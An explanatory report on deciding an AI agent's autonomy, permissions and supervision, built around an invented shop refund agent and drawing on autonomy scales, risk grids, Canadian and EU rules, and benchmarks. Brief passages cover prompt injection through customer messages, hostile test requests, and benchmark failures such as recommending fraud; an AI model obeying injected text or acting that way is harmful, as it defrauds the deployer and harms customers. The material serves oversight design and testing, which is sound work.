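# How organisations decide what an AI system may do and how closely to supervise it

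## What is being decided, and the levels of autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages or change records, as well as answer questions. The organisation that builds an agent is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to work is its deployer. Sometimes one firm is both. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide which jobs it gets, what it may access or change while doing them, and how closely people will supervise it. Firms have long made such decisions about employees and machines. For AI agents, researchers and companies have begun to set out these choices as scales of autonomy, which grade how much an agent does without a person.

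### One agent, four decisions

This section and later ones use an invented example. An online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. A customer might write that a lamp arrived broken, never arrived, or is the wrong colour. Until now, clerks have read each message, looked up the order, checked the shop's refund policy, and paid or declined. If each request takes two minutes, that is about 33 hours of work a day, or slightly more than four full-time clerks. The shop now wants an AI agent to do some or all of this work.

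Its managers have four things to settle. The first is the task. "Handle refunds" is too loose a description because it covers both parcels that the courier has already reported lost, which need hardly any judgement, and disputes in which the shop suspects fraud. The second is the setting, which includes the customers, languages and channels the agent will deal with, and whether it will work in a quiet February or in the week after Christmas, when requests pile up. The third is permissions, which are the accounts and tools the agent gets. It might be allowed to read order records but not card details, and to pay out up to $50 an order, or nothing at all.

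Supervision is everything people or tools do to check, correct or stop the agent while it works. A clerk may have to approve a refund before it goes out (prior approval), or may check all refunds or a sample afterwards (retrospective review). The agent, or a rule built around it, may also pass a hard case to a clerk (escalation). The operating envelope is the shop's written limits on what the agent may do, covering its tasks, accounts, amounts, tools and conditions.

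### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability, authority and autonomy are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Capability is what an agent can do when tested. Authority is what it has permission to do, however capable it is. Autonomy is how far its designers let it act without a person's involvement.

An AI system's capability, authority and autonomy can change separately. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $50 an order and a clerk approves every payment. If the developer swaps in a better model, one that can read photographs and tell a cracked lamp from a scratched one, capability goes up but the limit and the approval stay the same. If the shop instead keeps the old model and the approval but raises the limit to $200, only authority changes. If it keeps the old model and the $50 limit but lets refunds go out at once, with the clerk reading a sample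 the next morning, only autonomy changes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same distinction. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching can do little but has a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback can do a lot but has little autonomy. They call the range of actions that an agent's tools allow its "agency", which is roughly what this report calls authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also defines autonomy separately from permission, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action and still face limits on how independently the action can go ahead.

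Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean what an agent can do rather than what it is allowed to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures it as the extent to which an agent can complete a task without direct human intervention. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, treat it as a capacity to operate without outside guidance. They also report that "agent" has no agreed definition, and that OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties when they explain it. The capability sense of "autonomy" is fine, but a manager who reads that a new model is "more autonomous" in this sense learns only about what it can finish alone in a test. The manager still has to decide how many refunds it may pay unchecked.

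The three are defined independently, but in practice they affect each other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that an agent running with less human involvement has fewer people catching its errors, so the deployer has to confine it to actions the model handles reliably by itself. A stronger model loosens that constraint. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) goes further, grading systems on five levels of capability and setting the highest degree of autonomy the company may allow at each level.

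Zheng and colleagues' ceiling looks too low at the bottom of their scale, where a system that only recognises patterns may run only when a person calls it. A rule that refunds every parcel the courier has marked as lost involves no planning, and a shop could sensibly leave it running unattended. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent that is not very capable can act autonomously on simple tasks with clear bounds. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table of ceilings. It seems more defensible to limit a system's autonomy on each task according to its capability on that task.

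### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator at level 1, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer at level 5. To show that this role is a design choice, they describe five agents that differ only in how they involve the user. All five have the same model, tools and computer, and receive the same request from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

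In the shop example below, the clerk is the user, and the customer is someone the agent's actions affect. This departs from Feng and colleagues, who define the user as whoever issues the initial request. Their definition would make the customer the user of the refund agent, but the customer does not supervise it. Their scale fits a person who both wants the work done and watches it happen, and in a business those are often different people.

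At level 1 the user is an operator. The user does the planning, and the agent either works when called on or offers a suggestion and waits. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level, which they recommend for high-stakes expert work and for people who are still learning a skill. In the shop, a clerk still opens and decides each of the 1,000 requests, but works faster because the agent summarises a long email thread on demand, finds the relevant clause of the policy, or drafts a reply.

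At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. Both can plan, delegate and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over a task at any time. This requires a shared view of progress and a way to transfer control in both directions. The refund agent and the clerk would work from one queue, with the agent handling broken parcels and the clerk handling long, angry letters. The clerk could also open a case the agent had half finished, rewrite the reply and complete it. Users and agents communicate most at this level, so a shop that moves from operator to collaborator should not expect its clerks to be less busy at first.

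At level 3 the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it, comment, and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work or edit it directly. Our refund agent would go through the queue by itself and bring the clerk open questions, such as how to treat a parcel that the courier left with a neighbour, which the policy does not mention. If the clerk dislikes how the agent handled a batch, the clerk tells it to redo the batch. How well this works depends largely on when the agent asks and what it asks about, and Feng and colleagues leave both as open design problems.

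An approver, at level 4, hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential. In Feng and colleagues' example, a consultant, at level 3, might have to describe what the final report should contain, while an approver accepts or rejects a format the agent has already picked. Users can also set the conditions for approval in advance. The clerk might require the refund agent to stop for any payment above $50 and for any customer's second claim in a month. If one request in twenty meets those conditions, the clerk reviews 50 a day, which takes under two hours instead of 33. However, the clerk may begin to approve requests without reading them, and the conditions may miss the cases that matter.

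The observer at level 5 can read the agent's activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch. There is no other control. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles on its own, so the refund agent would pay or decline all 1,000 requests, and a clerk who noticed one bad refund in progress could stop it only by stopping everything. Feng and colleagues think that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed environments from which no harm can escape, and for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse. Their examples are research systems, among them The AI Scientist, which automates scientific research from start to finish. (Their placing of products dates from June 2025, and products change.)

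The scale grades what the user can do while the agent is working and covers little of what happens afterwards. A shop whose clerks check every refund the next morning and recover the mistaken ones could be at level 5, and so could a shop that never checks. Most people would consider the first shop much better supervised. Managers therefore need to specify how the agent's work will be reviewed afterwards as well as its level, because the level alone leaves part of the supervision undecided.

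### Two older scales

The best-known scale of automation is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. It has six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines each level by how the driver and the system share the moment-to-moment work of driving, and by who takes over when something fails. From level 3 up, the system does all of that work while it is engaged. J3016 also defines an "operational design domain", which the guide from ANSI, the American standards institute, explains as the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. It is partly similar to an agent's operating envelope.

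Two details in J3016 carry over well. First, the level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, and a car may have several features at different levels. The same car is at level 1 with adaptive cruise control on and at level 0 with everything switched off. Second, a person's role is the one the design assigns, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road under cruise control still has the role of driver, just as a clerk who approves refunds without reading them is still an approver. The level describes the arrangement but doesn't show whether it works, which has to be tested separately.

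*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A single system therefore has four levels of automation, one for each function. The shop could automate all of the gathering (the agent pulls the order, the courier's record and the customer's past claims for all 1,000 requests) and most of the analysis, while the agent only recommends a decision and the clerk makes the payment. That arrangement is hard to place on the scale of Feng and colleagues, because the clerk keeps every decision, as an operator does, but the agent starts work on each request without waiting for a call. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing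 it. A clerk who used to judge refunds and now reviews an agent's recommendations has a new job, and may not have been trained for it.

### What a single number hides

The main objection to scales like that of Feng and colleagues is that they assign one level to an agent that does several different tasks. The shop's refund agent reads records, writes to customers and pays out money, and perhaps it can close an account that looks fraudulent. Calling it "a level 4 agent" suggests that it has the same autonomy throughout a case, and that a mistaken look-up deserves the same care as a mistaken payment. The label also draws attention to the agent and away from how work is divided between it and people, which may differ from one step to the next.

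Different scales also give the same arrangement different numbers. A refund agent that prepares every payment and waits for a clerk to approve it is at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues would put it at A3, where agents act under supervision and with approval or a way to reverse the action, because their A4 does not require approval of individual actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* puts it at A2. A shop therefore learns very little from the level a vendor advertises unless the vendor names the scale.

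Setting a level of autonomy for each action answers this objection. SAE does something similar by tying levels to features, and Safin and Balta describe how to build it for agents. One method is a checkpoint, where the agent always pauses at a chosen step, however good or bad its output looks. This makes the person an approver at that step without changing their role in the rest of the work. Another is escalation, where the agent stops because its confidence is low, the inputs conflict, or the case is outside its scope.

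Their main example is a public body that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. In the initial design, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers removed that checkpoint and routed only low-confidence items to an expert, so the system runs at level 5 on items it classifies with high confidence and level 4 on the others. The case shows that one system can run at two levels, but Safin and Balta give no accuracy figures and no value for the confidence threshold, so readers cannot judge how well this system performs.

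For the refund agent, an operating envelope with a level for each action might look like this. The amounts are only for illustration.

| Action | What the agent may do | Clerk's role |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order and the policy | Anything it needs | Observer (level 5) |
| Refund up to $50 | Pay at once; a clerk reads a sample the next day | Observer (level 5) |
| Refund of more than $50, up to $200 | Prepare the payment and wait | Approver (level 4) |
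| Refund above $200 | Summarise the case when a clerk asks | Operator (level 1) |
| Close an account for suspected fraud | Nothing | Outside the agent's authority |

This answers most of the objection but not all of it, because actions add up. If every request were for $50, the agent in the table could pay out $50,000 in a day without a clerk approving anything. If the limit applied to each payment and not to each order, the agent could issue an $80 refund as two $40 payments without approval. So the envelope needs limits on totals as well as on single actions. Zheng and colleagues make a related point about capability. In one of their systems, each component completes only narrow tasks, but together the components find a fault, trace its cause and repair it, so the company grades the assembled system. Organisations that set levels for single actions likewise need to check what those actions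 can do in combination.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, raise a deeper doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation, which are based on how people process information, may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems. Setting a level for each action doesn't solve this problem. The shop can require a clerk to approve every refund above $50, but it still has to find out how the clerk actually handles the fiftieth such refund of the day.

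### Who decides

Feng and colleagues address developers, who choose first because they build the controls. If a developer provides no way for a person to take over a half-finished case, no deployer can run the agent with its user as a collaborator. Developers also set the defaults, which busy customers will probably leave in place. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run.

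The deployer chooses a level of autonomy within the limits of what the developer has built, and knows things the developer does not, such as what a wrong refund costs a particular shop. Zheng and colleagues describe how their company, ExxonMobil, makes this choice. Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level it can be given, and then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable. The lowest level leaves a person in full control, and if even that is too risky, the system goes back for redesign. ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below the highest their capability allowed. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run without step-by-step supervision, but a person approves the consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports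 a year. It could act under supervision but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

This is a company's account of its own practice, and it leaves measuring how far reviewers agree on levels to future work. But it shows that a deployer can deliberately give a system less autonomy than it is capable of handling. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

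According to Safin and Balta, two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, set hard limits on the authority and autonomy an organisation can give an agent. The laws limit authority by restricting the data and systems the agent may reach, and they limit autonomy by reserving some decisions for people. An organisation cannot exceed these limits to work faster, however good its agent is.

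Individual users decide whatever is left, which can be a lot. If the shop permits it, the clerk at level 4 may set the conditions for approval, and can then loosen supervision on a busy afternoon without a manager's decision. Customers can also take part. Safin and Balta describe another system, which matches applicants to public funding programmes. Before the search begins, the applicant checks the project profile the system has drawn up. The refund agent could similarly show customers the order and amount it has identified, and let them correct these before it does anything else.

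Feng and colleagues count an AI agent that issues requests as a user, so a second agent could approve the refund agent's payments and the system would still be at level 4. Safin and Balta count replacing a person with a second agent as an increase in autonomy. Safin and Balta's approach is safer for a shop that wants to know whether a person looked at a payment.

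## Grading a task by what an error would cost

The $50 and $200 limits in the refund agent's table were only examples. To set real limits, the shop has to list each action the agent can take and estimate what an error in it would cost.

### Splitting the job into actions

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a computer security agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore sets authority separately for each kind of action, such as reading data, sending email and deleting records. The security leader records these decisions in a table, along with who answers for the agent, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and which events or date will trigger a review. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by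 the training body SANS in which 39% of organisations described their use of AI for security work as informal, with no policy.

A job can also be split so that a person does the riskier part and agents do the rest. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a newsletter from the software company PostHog, describes an engineer who had to change an assumption built into every one of the company's feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off. The core change affected live customers and was hard to check automatically, so he made it by hand. He gave agents the less critical work of carrying the new logic over to the company's JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Flutter libraries.

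Once the shop has its list, it can grade each action on five properties. Severity is how much a wrong action would harm the shop or the customer. Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo the action. Ease of noticing matters because an unseen error goes on costing money. For example, customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but probably not about one that is too large. The number of people exposed can differ greatly between similar-looking actions. A reply reaches one customer, while an edit to the reply template reaches everyone who writes in that week. Finally, access to sensitive data or powerful tools can make a harmless-looking action risky. An agent that only reads records can still paste one customer's address into an email to another.

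### The grid of consequence and reversibility

Managers often reduce these properties to two. Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services firm Wipro, sets out the usual grid in an opinion article for the *Financial Express*. For each action, she considers how bad an error would be and how easily someone could reverse it. This gives four combinations, each with its own setting, shown here for four things the refund agent might do.

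| Action | Consequence of an error | Can the shop undo it? | Setting on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Low | Yes, by deleting the draft | Agent acts alone within tested limits |
| Pay $20 | Low | Hardly, since few customers send money back | Narrow permissions and a check before payment |
| Pay $5,000 | High | Hardly | A person authorises it |
| Change a customer's bank details | High | Yes, by restoring the old details | Agent acts within limits, if detection and rollback are robust |

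The settings for the first three actions are sensible. A draft is reversible only until someone sends it, so permission to draft must not include permission to send. Before a $20 payment, ordinary software can confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid at least $20 for it, and that nobody has already refunded it, so no clerk has to check. The fourth setting is too permissive, for reasons explained below.

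Yoon's grid also uses how hard a mistake is to undo, but it replaces consequence with how easy the work is to check. Under Arun's grid, the agent would handle the draft reply alone. Under Yoon's, a person would stay involved, because no automatic test can determine whether an apology sounds sincere. Yoon's answer seems better here, and a shop whose clerks read drafts before sending them already follows it. But her grid doesn't account for severity. A $20 refund and a $5,000 refund get the same level because they are equally easy to check against the order and equally hard to recover.

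How far to trust an agent depends partly on the model, because the expected harm from an action is the harm an error would do multiplied by the chance of one, and a better model can lower that chance. Yoon also argues that trust depends entirely on the task, which goes too far. Arun's position is easier to defend: the seriousness and reversibility of an action's consequences determine how much autonomy the agent starts with, and its proven capability determines how far the shop can then increase it.

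### Where the grid fails

The grid grades one action at a time, so it doesn't account for how small payments add up, as they did under the $50 limit. Suppose 600 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests end in a $20 refund. If 2% of these refunds are wrong, the shop loses 12 × $20 = $240 a day, or about $88,000 a year. That is more than it would lose from seventeen wrong payments of $5,000.

An agent's errors may also arrive together. When one clerk misreads a clause of the refund policy, the other clerks still get it right. When the agent misreads the clause, it may get every affected request wrong, and customers who find a message that always brings in $20 can tell their friends. The loss then depends heavily on how soon someone notices:

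loss before discovery = amount per action × wrong actions per day × days until someone notices

The shop would lose $12,000 if all 600 of a day's refunds were wrong and a clerk noticed the next morning. It would lose about $360,000 if the errors continued until someone found them in the monthly accounts, even though each payment is rated low consequence on the grid.

A daily cap on payments would stop a sudden surge of fraudulent claims, but it has to be at least $12,000 to let ordinary work through, so it would miss a steady error hidden in a normal day's total. A limit on refunds per customer would catch some repeated claims. To catch the steady error, the shop needs someone to check finished cases, which takes clerks' time.

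The other failure concerns reversibility. Suppose a thief poses as a customer and asks the shop to send future refunds to a new bank account. A clerk can restore the old details in a minute, but if a $5,000 refund has already gone out, the money is probably lost. Arun notes that reversing an action may not repair the harm it caused, but she doesn't take this into account when placing actions on her grid. The change of bank details should be in the same place on the grid as the $5,000 payment, because it determines where such payments go.

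It helps to grade an action together with what it makes possible. The shop could then let the agent record new bank details, provided that the payment system sends no money to them for three days and the customer is notified at the old email address. The delay leaves time to reverse the change before any money is sent. Some harms cannot be reversed. If the agent emails a customer's address to an abusive former partner, deleting the email from the shop's records does not protect the customer, so the only useful control is one that acts before the email is sent.

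### From grades to an operating envelope

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for turning such an assessment into an operating envelope. An organisation writes down what the agent is for and which legal and other duties apply. It then lists the ways the work could go wrong and, for each one, specifies what tests must show before launch, which controls must hold while the agent runs, and what records to keep. The resulting envelope includes the usual limits on actions, accounts, amounts and tools. It also specifies which outside parties the agent may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, when it must escalate and when it loses its authority. The decision covers simultaneous actions, the order of actions and total exposure, all of which the grid leaves out.

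The method summarises the envelope with five Risk-Aligned Independence Levels, another scale whose numbers do not match those of Feng and colleagues. At level 0 the agent finds and presents information. At level 1 it recommends, and a person decides and acts. At level 2 it can act, but a person must approve each consequential action. At level 3 it carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval and escalates at set boundaries, and at level 4 it coordinates broader tasks under general supervision. The levels apply to single actions, so the refund agent might be at level 3 for $20 payments and at level 1 or 2 for $5,000 ones. The grid does not determine whether level 1 or level 2 applies to the larger payments, because a person authorises them at both levels, although at level 1 the clerk also makes the payment.

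Something other than the agent has to enforce an envelope for it to work. "Never change bank details" is a weak limit if it exists only in the agent's instructions, because the agent might misinterpret it. A customer's message may also contain text that the agent mistakes for a new instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Permissions avoid both problems. If the agent's credentials do not allow it to write to the bank-details field, any attempt to do so fails. Cuneo and colleagues recommend independent enforcement for consequential prohibitions wherever feasible, since filters that inspect an agent's inputs and outputs miss some cases. Zeltser cites similar advice from OWASP, a software security group, that an agent summarising email should not have permission to send or delete it. Where a tool's settings cannot express a limit, he falls back on a manual check.

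Cuneo and colleagues describe a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and helps clients pay them. A client approves each payment in the bank's own interface, and the approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and date. If any of these details changes afterwards, the payment service rejects the payment until the client approves again. The agent has no credential that would let it bypass this step. If the connection fails after a payment has gone through, the system finds out what happened before anyone pays again, because retrying without checking could pay the bill twice. New payments stop if a required payment control fails.

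The refund agent could use most of these controls. A clerk's approval of an $80 refund should not carry over to an $800 one, and a slow connection should not cause a customer to be refunded twice. Under its assessment, the bank may build and test the assistant but not deploy it. If the missing controls later pass their tests, the bank could authorise level 2 for payments. Managing a client's investments within set limits might justify level 3, but only after a separate assessment.

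The bank in the example is invented, and Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the method improves real deployment decisions. The method also leaves the final choice of level to judgement, so two careful teams could grade the same agent differently. A small shop could not complete the whole assessment for every tool it buys, so it should probably first copy the independent enforcement of the few limits that matter most.

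### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government uses a formula instead. Its departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire, for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

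A team first fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, account for 55 points. Questions about impact account for 52 and cover effects on rights, health, money and the environment, as well as how lasting and reversible the decision is. The remaining points are for the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

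A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the team has done to reduce the risks. They cover whom it consulted, the quality of its data, privacy, and whether people can challenge a decision. If the team earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the impact level.

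| Impact level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts to consult | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | The system may | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person | At least two | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

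The score ranges are those in force in May 2026. The other columns follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendment that took effect on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV, and the same numbers of experts, but it required no special approval at the two lower levels. The assessment tool now cites section numbers that differ from the draft's, so the adopted wording may differ too, and a department should check it.

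Under the draft, people still monitor quality at levels I and II and can override the system. At levels III and IV, they also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. In peer review, experts, for example from a university or another government body, examine the system before launch, and the department publishes their review or a plain-language summary.

Suppose a department plans a system to decide on a housing benefit, and the department's answers earn 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at level III and an officer must make each final decision. If the team earns 62 points for reducing risks, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, where it may decide alone. With 61 points it would have stayed at level III. A team that wants to avoid the cost of officers therefore has a strong reason to look for one more point.

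Another weakness of adding up points is that low scores on data and design can offset severe harm. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, and none for anything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. That is level II, so the system could make decisions with the gravest possible effects without any officer having to agree. A real project would almost certainly score points elsewhere too. A rule that certain answers always lead to level III or IV would prevent such offsetting. The instructions also tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system can look safer because its team couldn't answer the risk questions.

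Teams complete the questionnaire again before launch, publish the results, and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's scope changes. This lets outsiders see how a department justified its level, whereas most organisations that deploy AI publish nothing comparable. The questionnaire's main limitation for an agent is that it gives a whole project a single level. If the shop used the questionnaire, drafting a reply and changing bank details would get the same level.

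### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's approach is closer to grading single actions. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has no points or fixed levels. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses for agents, limit their access to tools and data, and decide when a person must give approval. A shop could apply this advice directly to the refund agent, but nobody would check whether it had.

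The EU AI Act, which is binding law, sorts systems mainly by intended purpose. Its high-risk categories include systems for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. They do not include handling refunds. If the shop also used its agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it might be assessing their creditworthiness, and that use could count as high-risk. The fictional bank described by Cuneo and colleagues rules out credit decisions from the start, but its assistant would still have to tell EU customers that they are dealing with an AI system, because that duty also applies outside the high-risk categories.

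For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to build in the means for effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Canada requires a person to make each final decision from level III up, but neither article generally does. The Act is more specific than Canada's table about what a supervisor must be able to do, but allows more discretion over when the supervisor has to step in.

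The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

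## Testing a system against the job before assigning it

Before the refund agent handles real money, the shop needs to know what an error would cost and have a good estimate of how often the agent will make one. A vendor will usually offer a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Managers can use these scores to rule out weak models, but a high score does not show that an agent can handle refunds.

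### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A score depends on the tasks as much as on the model. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairly small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on the GSM8K benchmark and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH, although the makers of both benchmarks describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. A benchmark's name can also be misleading. The makers of MedCalcBench present it as a test of medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that success depends largely on picking the right details out of the information supplied.

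ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") grades tasks and models on the same 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much of it there is. Amount has its own scale because ten simple sums are harder to get all right than one but need no more mathematics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on a sample its grades agreed closely with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model graded 4 for logical reasoning should correctly answer about half the questions graded 4 on that scale.

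The researchers also trained a small statistical model to predict, from a question's grades, whether a given language model would answer it correctly. They scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the language model got right had a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they held back whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. A benchmark average gets 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success.

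Refunds at a particular shop are probably most like a held-back benchmark. At 0.75, the predictions put one pair in four in the wrong order, so a shop that used them to send hard requests to a clerk would still leave the agent many requests it would get wrong. The predictions are better at estimating overall success rates, with an average error of about four percentage points on held-back benchmarks. The method therefore looks more useful for estimating how many refunds will go wrong than for identifying which ones.

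Microsoft's web summary of this research, *ADeLe*, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is a different measure from accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. The same researchers' preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), adds that the drop on held-back benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many current agents use such models. The most accurate model in the experiment was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which newer models have overtaken, and all the models answered written questions without using tools or dealing with customers. A shop could grade its requests by what they demand in the same way, but it would need to check again how accurate the predictions are.

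### A benchmark made of real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built by OpenAI's researchers that is much closer to paid work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned things they had produced at work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the main results come from 220 of those tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled products from a model and a professional, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

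Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 was more accurate, while Claude was better at layout and appearance, so a shop that cares about paying the right amount might have preferred GPT-5 despite its lower overall score. Several generations of models have come out since, so the scores are now useful mainly as an example of how to test.

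Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate how badly GPT-5 had failed when its work lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer and recommending fraud. A win rate counts all losses equally, so the shop should record the severity of each failure as well as the number of failures.

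Checking a model's work takes up much of the time the model saves. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than a professional. However, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the work goes only 1.12 times faster if the professional reviews each attempt and redoes the unsatisfactory ones. They note that this estimate doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes, and that professionals' own work often needs review too.

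In retail, the strongest models came close to matching the professionals, but GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data, a company's own software or communication between people, and the refund agent needs all three. The tasks also came with full instructions. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The refund agent would have to work out even more from an angry customer's message such as "it came broken AGAIN".

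### Building a test from the shop's own cases

The shop can apply GDPval's method to its own requests. Suppose it draws 400 at random from the past year, so that the week after Christmas makes up its usual share of the sample. It then adds 100 requests of rare kinds and 100 hostile ones, in which someone tries to get money or information they are not entitled to. The table gives pass marks the managers might set; all the figures are invented.

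| Part of the test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of last year's requests | 400 | At least as many correct decisions as the clerks made, and at most 1% of refunds wrong |
| Rare kinds of request | 100 | At least 95% decided correctly or passed to a clerk |
| Hostile requests | 100 | No payment or disclosure outside the operating envelope |

The rare cases need their own group because a random sample can easily miss them. If one request in 500 involves a gift that the recipient wants to return without telling the buyer, a sample of 400 has a 45% chance of containing none. The managers should also keep the two groups' results separate. If the agent gets 392 of the 400 ordinary requests right (98%) and 60 of the 100 rare ones, the combined figure of 90.4% understates its accuracy on an ordinary day and greatly overstates its accuracy on the rare cases.

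The shop should write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result, because a manager who has already paid for the agent will find it easy to argue afterwards that 96% is close enough to 98%. It can base the marks on the costs worked out earlier. If the shop will accept losing $120 a day on its 600 daily refunds of $20, at most 1% of them can be wrong. About 240 of the 400 sampled requests would end in a refund, so the agent fails if it gets more than two of those wrong.

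The shop then needs an answer key. It can't simply use what its clerks decided at the time, because some of those decisions were wrong. Published tests can contain errors too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models' accuracy was much higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50. Two experienced clerks could decide each of the shop's cases afresh, with a third settling disagreements.

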